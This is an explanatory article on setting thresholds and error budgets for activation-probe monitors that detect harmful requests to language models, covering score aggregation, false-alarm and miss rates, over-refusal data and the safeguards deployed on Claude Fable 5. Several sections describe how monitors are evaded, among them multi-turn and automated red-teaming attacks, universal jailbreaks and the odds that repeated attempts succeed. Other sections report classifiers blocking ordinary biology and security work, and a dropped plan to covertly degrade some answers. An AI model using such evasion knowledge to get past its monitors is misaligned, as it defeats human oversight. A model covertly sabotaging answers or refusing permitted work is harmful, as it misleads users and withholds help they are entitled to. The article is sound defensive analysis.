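# Setting asymmetric error budgets for activation-based monitors of harmful content

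## How a probe's score becomes an intervention

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text and outputs a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. Companies that offer language models to the public use probes to catch harmful requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training. A monitor that runs alongside the model is a second line of defence. When its score passes a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the system blocks the answer, sends the exchange for a closer check, moves the user to a less capable model, or logs the event for later review.

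Wherever the operator puts the threshold, some harmful exchanges will score below it and some harmless ones above. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false alarm interrupts a chemistry student, while a missed detection may give someone part of a weapon recipe. The operator can account for this difference with an error budget, which sets an upper limit on one kind of error, and then make the other as small as possible within that limit.

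### From hidden states to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers are the token's activations, and the list is its hidden state at that layer. Later layers use the hidden state to predict the next token. Good prediction depends on what the text is about, so hidden states carry information about topic and intent, even though nobody designed any particular number to represent either.

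A linear probe extracts that information with a weighted sum. In the standard version, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) contrasts with asking a language model to do the monitoring, the probe is a logistic regression on hidden-layer activations. Write *h* for the hidden state, *w* for a list of weights of the same length, and *b* for a single number, the bias. Then

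*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

*s* = σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first line multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result, *z*, is the logit, which can be any number. The second line applies the sigmoid function, which maps the logit to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −4 becomes 0.018.

Training uses examples labelled 1 if harmful and 0 if benign, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores are as close to the labels as possible. The language model itself does not change. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained one set of probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Developers also have to choose which layers to use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues used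 one layer from the middle of the model (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one list (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). About 1.4% of the jailbreaks in their test set got past that probe, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

The probe gives one score per token, but the operator has to act on a whole prompt or exchange, so the token scores must be combined into one number. Averaging is the simplest method, but it fails on long inputs, where harmless text outweighs a short harmful passage. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, the mean is about 0.02. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.9, but then a single stray token can raise an alarm.

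An exponential moving average is a compromise between the two. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute it token by token, as half the current score plus half the previous average, and keep the highest value it reaches. In the same prompt, the ten harmful tokens raise the average to about 0.90, while a single stray token at 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.46. In their tests, the probe that used the plain mean did worse than the smallest language model they trained as a classifier, and the moving-average probe performed about as well as the mid-sized ones.

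Other methods learn how much weight to give each token. An attention probe computes these weights from the activations and takes the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of probe raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so they replaced the weighted average with a maximum, or with the highest average over any ten-token window. Another method appends a question to the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful material, and probes the hidden state at the question's last token. This adds some work for the main model on every prompt. Smoothing can be applied during the probe's training as well as its use, which affects both false alarms and missed detections.

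### From a score to an action

In the last step, the system compares the combined score with a threshold, τ, and intervenes if the score is higher. Otherwise, the model continues. A monitor that covers the model's answer as well as the prompt can repeat this comparison at each new token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The response to an alarm depends on the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause the answer on the user's screen while a separate check of the content runs. If the check confirms harm, the system blocks the answer. If not, the text resumes, and the false alarm has only briefly delayed the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a cascade at Anthropic, which also runs a second check by sending exchanges that score above the probe's threshold to a larger classifier before refusing anything.

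Anthropic uses such probes to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google DeepMind uses them to screen for cyber misuse in Gemini, and OpenAI uses them on the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of monitoring on its internal traffic, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. It reuses hidden states that the main model has already computed, so it adds only the weighted sum. The usual alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation, has to do all its own computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the two using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 activations per layer, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model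 as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put a probe at roughly 0.1% of the main model's computation and their largest separate classifier at 25%. The 0.1% is illustrative, because the true figure depends on architectural details that Anthropic keeps confidential, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure matters little.

Probes use less compute than language models but are less reliable. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones, and changing the probe's design only partly solved the problem. Language models handled unfamiliar inputs better. A probe is also tied to the model it was built for. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

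### Counting the errors

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful (the base rate, π). The service sets its probe's threshold so that the probe catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the benign ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful (class 1) | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign (class 0) | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

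The 99,990 benign exchanges that set off an alarm are false alarms. The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is their share of all benign exchanges, here 1%. The 100 harmful exchanges that passed without an alarm are missed detections, or misses. The miss rate is 100 out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, or 10%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is one minus the miss rate, here 90%.

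Here, benign is class 0 and harmful is class 1, as in most work on probes. Statistics papers that treat one error as worse than the other often use class 0 for the class that is worse to misclassify. If that class is harmful content, a "type I error" in such a paper is a miss, where an engineer would expect a false alarm. Copying a formula without checking the class labels may therefore put a strict limit on the wrong error.

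In the table, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100,000 false alarms and 900 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If every alarm blocked an answer, the service would turn away more than a hundred legitimate exchanges for each harmful one it stopped. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% while keeping detection at 90% reduces the false alarms to about 5,000, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. True alarms would outnumber false ones only if the false-alarm rate fell below 0.009%.

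The general rule is short. With detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

true alarms / false alarms = (π / (1 − π)) × (*D* / *F*)

The first factor depends on the traffic, and the second depends on the probe and its threshold. *D* and *F* are each shares within one class, so they stay the same when the mix of harmful and benign traffic changes, provided the content within each class doesn't change. The ratio of true to false alarms does change with the mix. If harmful exchanges were ten times rarer, the better of the two monitors would produce 90 true alarms and still about 5,000 false ones.

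Both figures in the example are realistic. On the base rate, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns, just under 1 in 10,000, would break its harassment policy. For disallowed sexual content, the estimate was 7 in 10,000. Both estimates are for the model's outputs, not for harmful requests. The automatic labeller also produces false alarms, and OpenAI cautions that its labels can be imprecise for rare behaviour. There is no comparable public estimate for weapons-related requests, though Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in their cost calculations that harmful inputs are a negligible share of production traffic.

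The 0.05% figure is the share of queries that Anthropic's complete system flagged for refusal in a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 2025 and January 2026. An earlier version of the system had refused 0.38% of production traffic. On 10 million exchanges, that is 38,000 refusals instead of 5,000. Both figures are shares of all traffic and include any correct refusals, but harmful content is so rare that they are close to an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Both also describe the whole system. The probe alone flagged about 5.5% of traffic, a hundred times the final refusal rate, which was acceptable because its alarms led only to another check.

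### The curve behind the threshold

A pair of error rates describes a probe at one threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 gives a series of pairs, from no alarms to an alarm on everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots them, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. A useless probe gives a diagonal line because it flags harmful and benign content at equal rates. A good probe's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are rare.

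The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes all this in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 with perfect separation.

Researchers use AUROC to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether monitors benefit from access to the computations that produced a model's behaviour. They trained some monitors on the original run and others on the same model's computations when it reprocessed an altered transcript, such as one with paraphrased text or different chat formatting. Monitors trained on the original run beat the strongest alternative every time, but by at most 0.014 AUROC. The task was to detect whether a hint or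 planted instruction had swayed the model's answer, so the result may not carry over to harmful content. It suggests that the case for probes rests more on their needing little compute than on their access to the original run. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes on jailbreak attempts, and that averaging the two worked better than using either alone.

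AUROC can be badly misleading for setting a threshold because it gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, and nearly all of them are higher than any public service could accept. Consider two imaginary probes. The first detects 90% of harmful content at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, then rises linearly to 100% detection at a false-alarm rate of 100%. The second rises linearly from zero to 100% detection at a false-alarm rate of 10% and stays there. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.05% the second detects only 0.5% of harmful content, compared with 90% for the first.

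Cunningham, Peng and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary AUROC and add that the detection rate at any single false-alarm rate is too noisy to replace it. They instead put the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale and measure the area only between 0.1% and 10%. That is a clear improvement, though the range still excludes 0.05%. The mismatch is probably smaller than it seems, because their benign test set included many prompts that merely look harmful, and the same probe would flag a larger share of that set than of ordinary traffic.

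### Why 0.5 is not a natural threshold

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, and 0.5 looks like the point where "probably benign" turns into "probably harmful". That is true, at best, for the mix of examples in the training data. Take a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and suppose its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. In real traffic the odds that an exchange with score *s* is harmful are

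(π / (1 − π)) × (*s* / (1 − *s*))

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an exchange that scores 0.5 has odds of 1 to 9,999 of being harmful, the same as one picked at random. Even odds require a score of 0.9999, or a logit of about 9.2 instead of 0.

Combining token scores makes the result even harder to read as a probability. The highest value of a moving average tends to rise with the length of the text, harmful or not, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. Even with perfect probabilities, raising an alarm whenever text is more likely harmful than not would be the right rule only if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad.

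Developers therefore use data to set the threshold. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on held-out examples, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary benign content. Either method can put the threshold far from 0.5, and both depend on a judgement about how much a false alarm matters.

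## What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If the alarm only starts a second check, the user may notice a short pause or nothing at all. If it blocks the answer, a student gets no help with a question about natural selection, or a programmer's automated job stops halfway. Developers and outside testers have counted how often false alarms happen, but they have hardly measured the harm each one does. The cost ratio (the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm) therefore still rests largely on judgement.

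### Kinds of cost

The best-measured harm from a false alarm is over-refusal, meaning refusal or degraded service on a legitimate request. In the milder form, the system sends the request to a less capable model, and the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. How much weaker the answer is depends on how much worse that model is at the task.

Interruptions matter most in agent work, where a model carries out a long job in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports a test of writing software exploits in which the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Those alarms were correct, but a false alarm at the same point could waste 27 turns of legitimate work.

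False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If people spent two minutes on each of the 100,000 or so false alarms in the earlier example, they would need about 3,300 hours. Large services therefore have another model do the first review, which uses computation instead of reviewers' time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a cascade in which a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The first stage used about 77% of the computation. Nearly all the traffic that reached the second stage must have been harmless, so close to a quarter of the computation went on rechecking false alarms.

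Lost trust and lost customers are the hardest effects of false alarms to quantify. The evidence is mostly what individual users and commentators have written, and much of it concerns Fable 5.

### Refusals in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that screened both prompts and answers for weapons-related content. The monitors were fine-tuned language models, not probes. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype tuned for robustness, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of real traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a usable product.

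An improved version, which guarded only against chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points from sampling error alone. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's rules, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. How much content the operator forbids can therefore account for a large part of the false-alarm rate.

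The improved version let through fewer attacks than the prototype when tested on a sample of those aimed at the prototype. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the improved version, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Even so, most of the prototype's refusals seem to have added no protection beyond what a better-trained classifier could provide.

The successor system flagged 0.05% of queries, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design. Most of the apparent fall from 0.38% must therefore have come from differences in thresholds, traffic or counting rather than from the new architecture.

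A probe's false-alarm rate may also be low on average across all traffic but high for chemists. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more benign science requests than separate classifiers did.

### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. To make the model safe for general use, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, they fell back to the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The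 programming interface (API) blocked flagged requests and gave a reason, unless the developer had turned on the fallback.

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8 by design. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist found that even "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

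For cybersecurity, the system card describes a cascade with an activation probe as its first stage, like the one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's later account of the biology classifier mentions no probe. The published figures for Fable 5 therefore describe whole systems, and readers cannot work out a probe's own false-alarm rate from them.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new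 classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for that increase. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

According to the same post, Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

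Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on 7 August. Staff rewrote the rules defining permitted and restricted content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users could then get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

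Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September.

### Why a fallback rate is not a false-alarm rate

The fallback rate of "under 5% of sessions" counts every alarm, right or wrong, as a share of all sessions, so it is not the false-alarm rate. The difference matters because Anthropic's classifiers also deliberately block a lot of legitimate work. It would hardly matter if they were meant to stop only harmful use, which is rare.

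Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. The classifiers are supposed to block high-risk dual use requests, even though most of the people making them may be honest professionals. Anthropic says that blocks on benign uses, such as debugging or log analysis, are likely to be false positives.

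Suppose that 30 of 1,000 sessions involve dual-use work, one of them malicious, and that all 30 fall back. Another 20 of the remaining 970 fall back by mistake, so the fallback rate is 5%. The operator counts only those 20 mistakes as false alarms, which gives a false-alarm rate of 20 out of 970, or 2.1%. If every harmless session that falls back counts, the rate is 49 out of 999, or 4.9%. Both definitions are reasonable, so anyone setting an error budget has to specify which one it uses.

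The session average is also a poor guide to the experience of the users most affected. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist faced a rate near 100% while the average stayed below 5%. The 85% reduction is relative to an unpublished starting rate, so we can't tell from it how many biology requests still trigger the classifier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a measurement closer to a true false-alarm rate. The company sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of these each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. The denominator is the right one, benign sessions in the field concerned. However, the result depends on the language model's judgement, and people may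 have asked the older models for different things than they would ask Fable 5.1.

### Benchmark scores under the safeguards

Outside evaluators encountered the same classifiers when they tried to measure Fable 5's capabilities. They had to decide whether to accept Opus 4.8's answers to flagged questions or count those questions as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compiles their results.

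Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, scored Fable 5 twice, once with fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and once with refusals counted as failures. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback answers to 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The alarms were the same in both cases, so the loss of almost 38 percentage points came from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 had answered correctly. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least that share of the questions.

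Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It accepted the fallback answers, and Fable 5 still ranked first with a blended score of 64.9.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, gives some idea of how switching models in the middle of a task affects the pass rate. The safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so the 5.2-point gap is not a clean measure of the switch's effect. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when it ran the test by itself. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't check it would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

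Vals AI's overall index suggests that a false alarm does little harm to the average customer, but its GPQA result suggests that a scientist can lose most of the product's value. An operator who assumes the same average harm for every false alarm will overestimate the harm to most customers and underestimate the harm to scientists.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

Researchers have built over-refusal benchmarks to measure false alarms without access to private traffic. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), extended the idea to 80,000 prompts written by language models.

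These prompts are deliberately hard, to test whether a monitor reacts to alarming words or to harmful intent, but few real users write like that. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this when they set their thresholds. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while raising refusals by no more than 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat and no more than 5 points on OR-Bench.

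Anthropic now runs a similar test, using benign prompts on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API without a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) and 0.49% on Claude.ai with one. Inadequate responses to harmful prompts were less common on Claude.ai, at 1.49% compared with 3.06% through the API. Both differences presumably came mostly from the model's own behaviour and not from a monitor, but the trade-off between refusing benign prompts and mishandling harmful ones is the same.

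*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test of the same model, got very different results. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
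| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about why an environmental change might favour tall giraffes. The classifier apparently reacted to biology as a subject, which fits Anthropic's statement that the classifier blocked nearly all biology at launch. Each block returned an error, and the tester warned that one such error could stop the whole job in a system of several cooperating agents. The samples are small, so even zero blocks in 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics is compatible with a true block rate of several percent. Anthropic can also retune the classifier at any time.

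How can one model have an over-refusal rate of 0.01% and a block rate of 36%? The two tests ask about different things, and they may count differently too. A test that counts only refusals gives full marks when a fallback model answers. Neither figure is the false-alarm rate on real traffic. That rate is a weighted average,

*F* = *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ

where each *F*ᵢ is the false-alarm rate for one kind of benign request and *w*ᵢ is that kind's share of benign traffic. A benchmark can estimate the separate rates, but only the operator knows the shares. In the MMLU test, the classifier blocked 32 of the 45 questions on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, or 71%. If such questions made up 2% of benign traffic and the classifier never triggered on anything else, the overall rate would be 1.4%.

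Specialist work can be even harder for safeguards to judge. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on a safety task, screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless stand-ins and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 of the harmless stand-ins and 71 of the toxin stand-ins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Whether a monitor or the model itself caused them, the refusals are weak evidence that a sequence is dangerous. If they were treated as alarms, an alarm would be only about 1.5 times as likely on a toxin as on a harmless sequence for Sonnet 5, and about 4 times as likely for Opus 4.8. At a realistic base rate of toxins, nearly all such alarms would be false.

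### Interventions on the model's activations

Some systems respond to danger by changing the model's computation. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the hidden state, for example to make the model more likely to refuse. Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states diverge from their usual values once it begins to produce harmful content.

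If such a change is always on, it also applies to harmless requests. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) made a model harder to jailbreak by amplifying internal features linked to refusal. The model's scores fell on several ordinary benchmarks, including on questions unrelated to refusal. Zou and colleagues reported little loss of capability from rerouting, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

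Another option is to let a probe decide when to intervene. Lee and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, where the system applies the vector only if the hidden state matches a stored pattern. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on a benign benchmark, *A*′ its accuracy with the intervention always on, and *F* the share of the benchmark's questions that the probe flags. If the probe is equally likely to flag questions that the model would get right and questions that it would get wrong, and the intervention does equal damage to both groups of flagged and unflagged questions, then

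accuracy with a probe = *A* − *F* × (*A* − *A*′)

Suppose steering lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% when applied to every question. If it is applied only to the 1% of questions that a probe flags, and accuracy on those falls by the same 10 points, overall accuracy is 79.9%. Even if accuracy on the flagged questions falls further, the overall loss cannot exceed *F*, the fraction of questions flagged, because the answers to unflagged questions do not change. However, the intervention now misses whatever the probe misses.

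Restricting an intervention to flagged requests protects users only if the probe rarely raises false alarms. Fable 5's safeguards had this restriction, yet they lowered its GPQA score by almost 38 points when nothing else answered the flagged requests. A developer who wants to show that a probe-controlled intervention is harmless should therefore test it on benign questions close to the forbidden topic, as well as on general benchmarks.

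Rerouting is harder to control in this way because it changes the model's weights. The operator would have to keep the altered weights separate and switch to them after an alarm.

In the first version of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic said its safeguards would reduce the quality of answers to requests about developing frontier AI, and that users would not be told when this happened. The passage, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists prompt changes, steering vectors and light fine-tuning as possible methods. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After an outcry, it dropped the plan within 48 hours and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like the others.

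Critics objected more to the filters' secrecy than to their strictness. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and considers the hidden ones the damaging part. Mowshowitz argued that the low trigger rate was the wrong thing to focus on, because people worrying about secret sabotage in 3% of their queries would be far worse than an obvious downgrade in 0.3% of cases. On this view, hidden interventions mainly harm people who never trigger them, since they can no longer tell a weak answer from a sabotaged one. Multiplying the number of false alarms by the harm from each one would leave this out.

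### The argument over starting strict

Anthropic argues that without a broad biology classifier, it would have had to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months, for programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a biologist who falls back to Opus can still use a capable model. Anthropic could also loosen the classifier once it had better data, and did so after about two months.

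According to Anthropic, the safety margin also helps protect against jailbreaks that nobody has yet discovered. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little more than the monitor would normally allow. If the monitor already blocks a wide range of probably harmless requests, such a jailbreak unlocks only those requests, not the dangerous ones. This protection requires some false alarms, and tests on known attacks would not reveal its benefit.

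Users compare a strict model with the alternatives. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to check his own product for security weaknesses. Claude found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions to verified security professionals, but he objected to waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up protections against data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights are public. He points out that criminals can also use such models without anyone's permission.

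His is a single, angry account. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Neither account shows how many people have left. If many do, the operator loses revenue and can no longer monitor those users, so any harmful requests they make elsewhere will not appear in its miss rate.

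The case for strict blocking depends on what the blocked model can do that others can't. In biology, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help available nowhere else, so a block there denies them that help. The vulnerability report that preceded the export controls is a much weaker case for strictness, because Anthropic found that older and smaller models could do everything in it. The new classifier still caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers.

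## What a missed detection costs, and why its rate is hard to measure

A missed detection, unlike a false alarm, leaves no record for the operator to check. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the 100 misses lie among about 9.9 million exchanges that raised no alarm. A reviewer who read those at random would find about one miss per 99,000 exchanges. Developers therefore measure the miss rate on harmful examples they have collected or written, and the result depends heavily on which examples they use.

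Misses also vary far more in the harm they do. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels, from none to critical, each several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low-severity one. A miss rate counts each as one miss, so two monitors that both miss 10% of harmful exchanges can let through very different amounts of harm.

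### Scarce and synthetic examples

Real attacks are rare, so developers often have language models write harmful examples, which can be easier to detect than real attacks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Reflection AI's language model Beam. They tested it on whole sessions, some from deployment and some from their own automated attack generator. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of benign sessions, the probe missed 7.9% of the harmful synthetic sessions and 27.3% of the harmful deployment sessions. When the limit was 5%, it missed 2.2% and 7.5%. At either setting, a developer with only synthetic sessions would have underestimated the miss rate on deployment data by more than a factor of three.

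The labels are uncertain too. A language model labelled these sessions, and when the researchers read passages that the probe had flagged but the model had labelled benign, many of those in harmful sessions looked harmful. If the labeller and the probe both fail to flag a harmful passage, it is not counted as a miss.

Small test sets also make the miss rate hard to measure. A monitor that catches all of 100 harmful examples could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that rate matters, because people seeking harmful help can try again.

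### Repeated attempts

Let *m* be the miss rate for one attempt and *k* the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of getting past the monitor, whatever happened to the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

The part in brackets is the chance that the monitor catches one attempt, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that the monitor catches all *k* attempts.

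| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The top row is close to a real case. According to Anthropic, its first constitutional classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. At 4.4%, 20 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some requests are much harder to get past the monitor than others. If half of all requests have a miss rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is 5%, but only 44% get through within 20 attempts. Resending the same prompt also does not help against a probe that reads prompts, because the activations and the score stay the same.

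Alfano and colleagues' results show how much requests can differ in their chance of success. Their automated attacker, working against fixed defences, got Beam to comply with 50 of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each. If every query had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on more than 99 objectives within 256 queries, but it succeeded on 84.

The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, especially when they find a universal jailbreak. Suppose a project needs answers to ten questions, and the attacker makes 20 attempts at each. With independent attempts and a 5% miss rate, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1%. Now suppose that one jailbreak in 20 works on every question and the others work on none. The average miss rate is still 5%, but an attacker who tries 20 different jailbreaks has a 64% chance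 of getting all ten answers.

### Three ways to measure misses

Developers publish three measures of how well a monitor catches attacks: its miss rate on a fixed test set, the share of successful attacks it leaves unflagged, and the effort red-teamers (people the developer pays or rewards for attacking its system) need to find a reliable bypass. The same monitor can look very different depending on the measure.

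Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe on five sets of cyberattack requests, at a single threshold. They also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same requests.

| Attack set | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
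| Automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's average is 16.5%, but a developer could report almost anything between 2% and 42% by changing the mix. Attackers can concentrate on whatever works best, so the bottom row is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Experts selected and labelled the short requests, while the other four sets are at least partly synthetic. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors caused some of the misses, but also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

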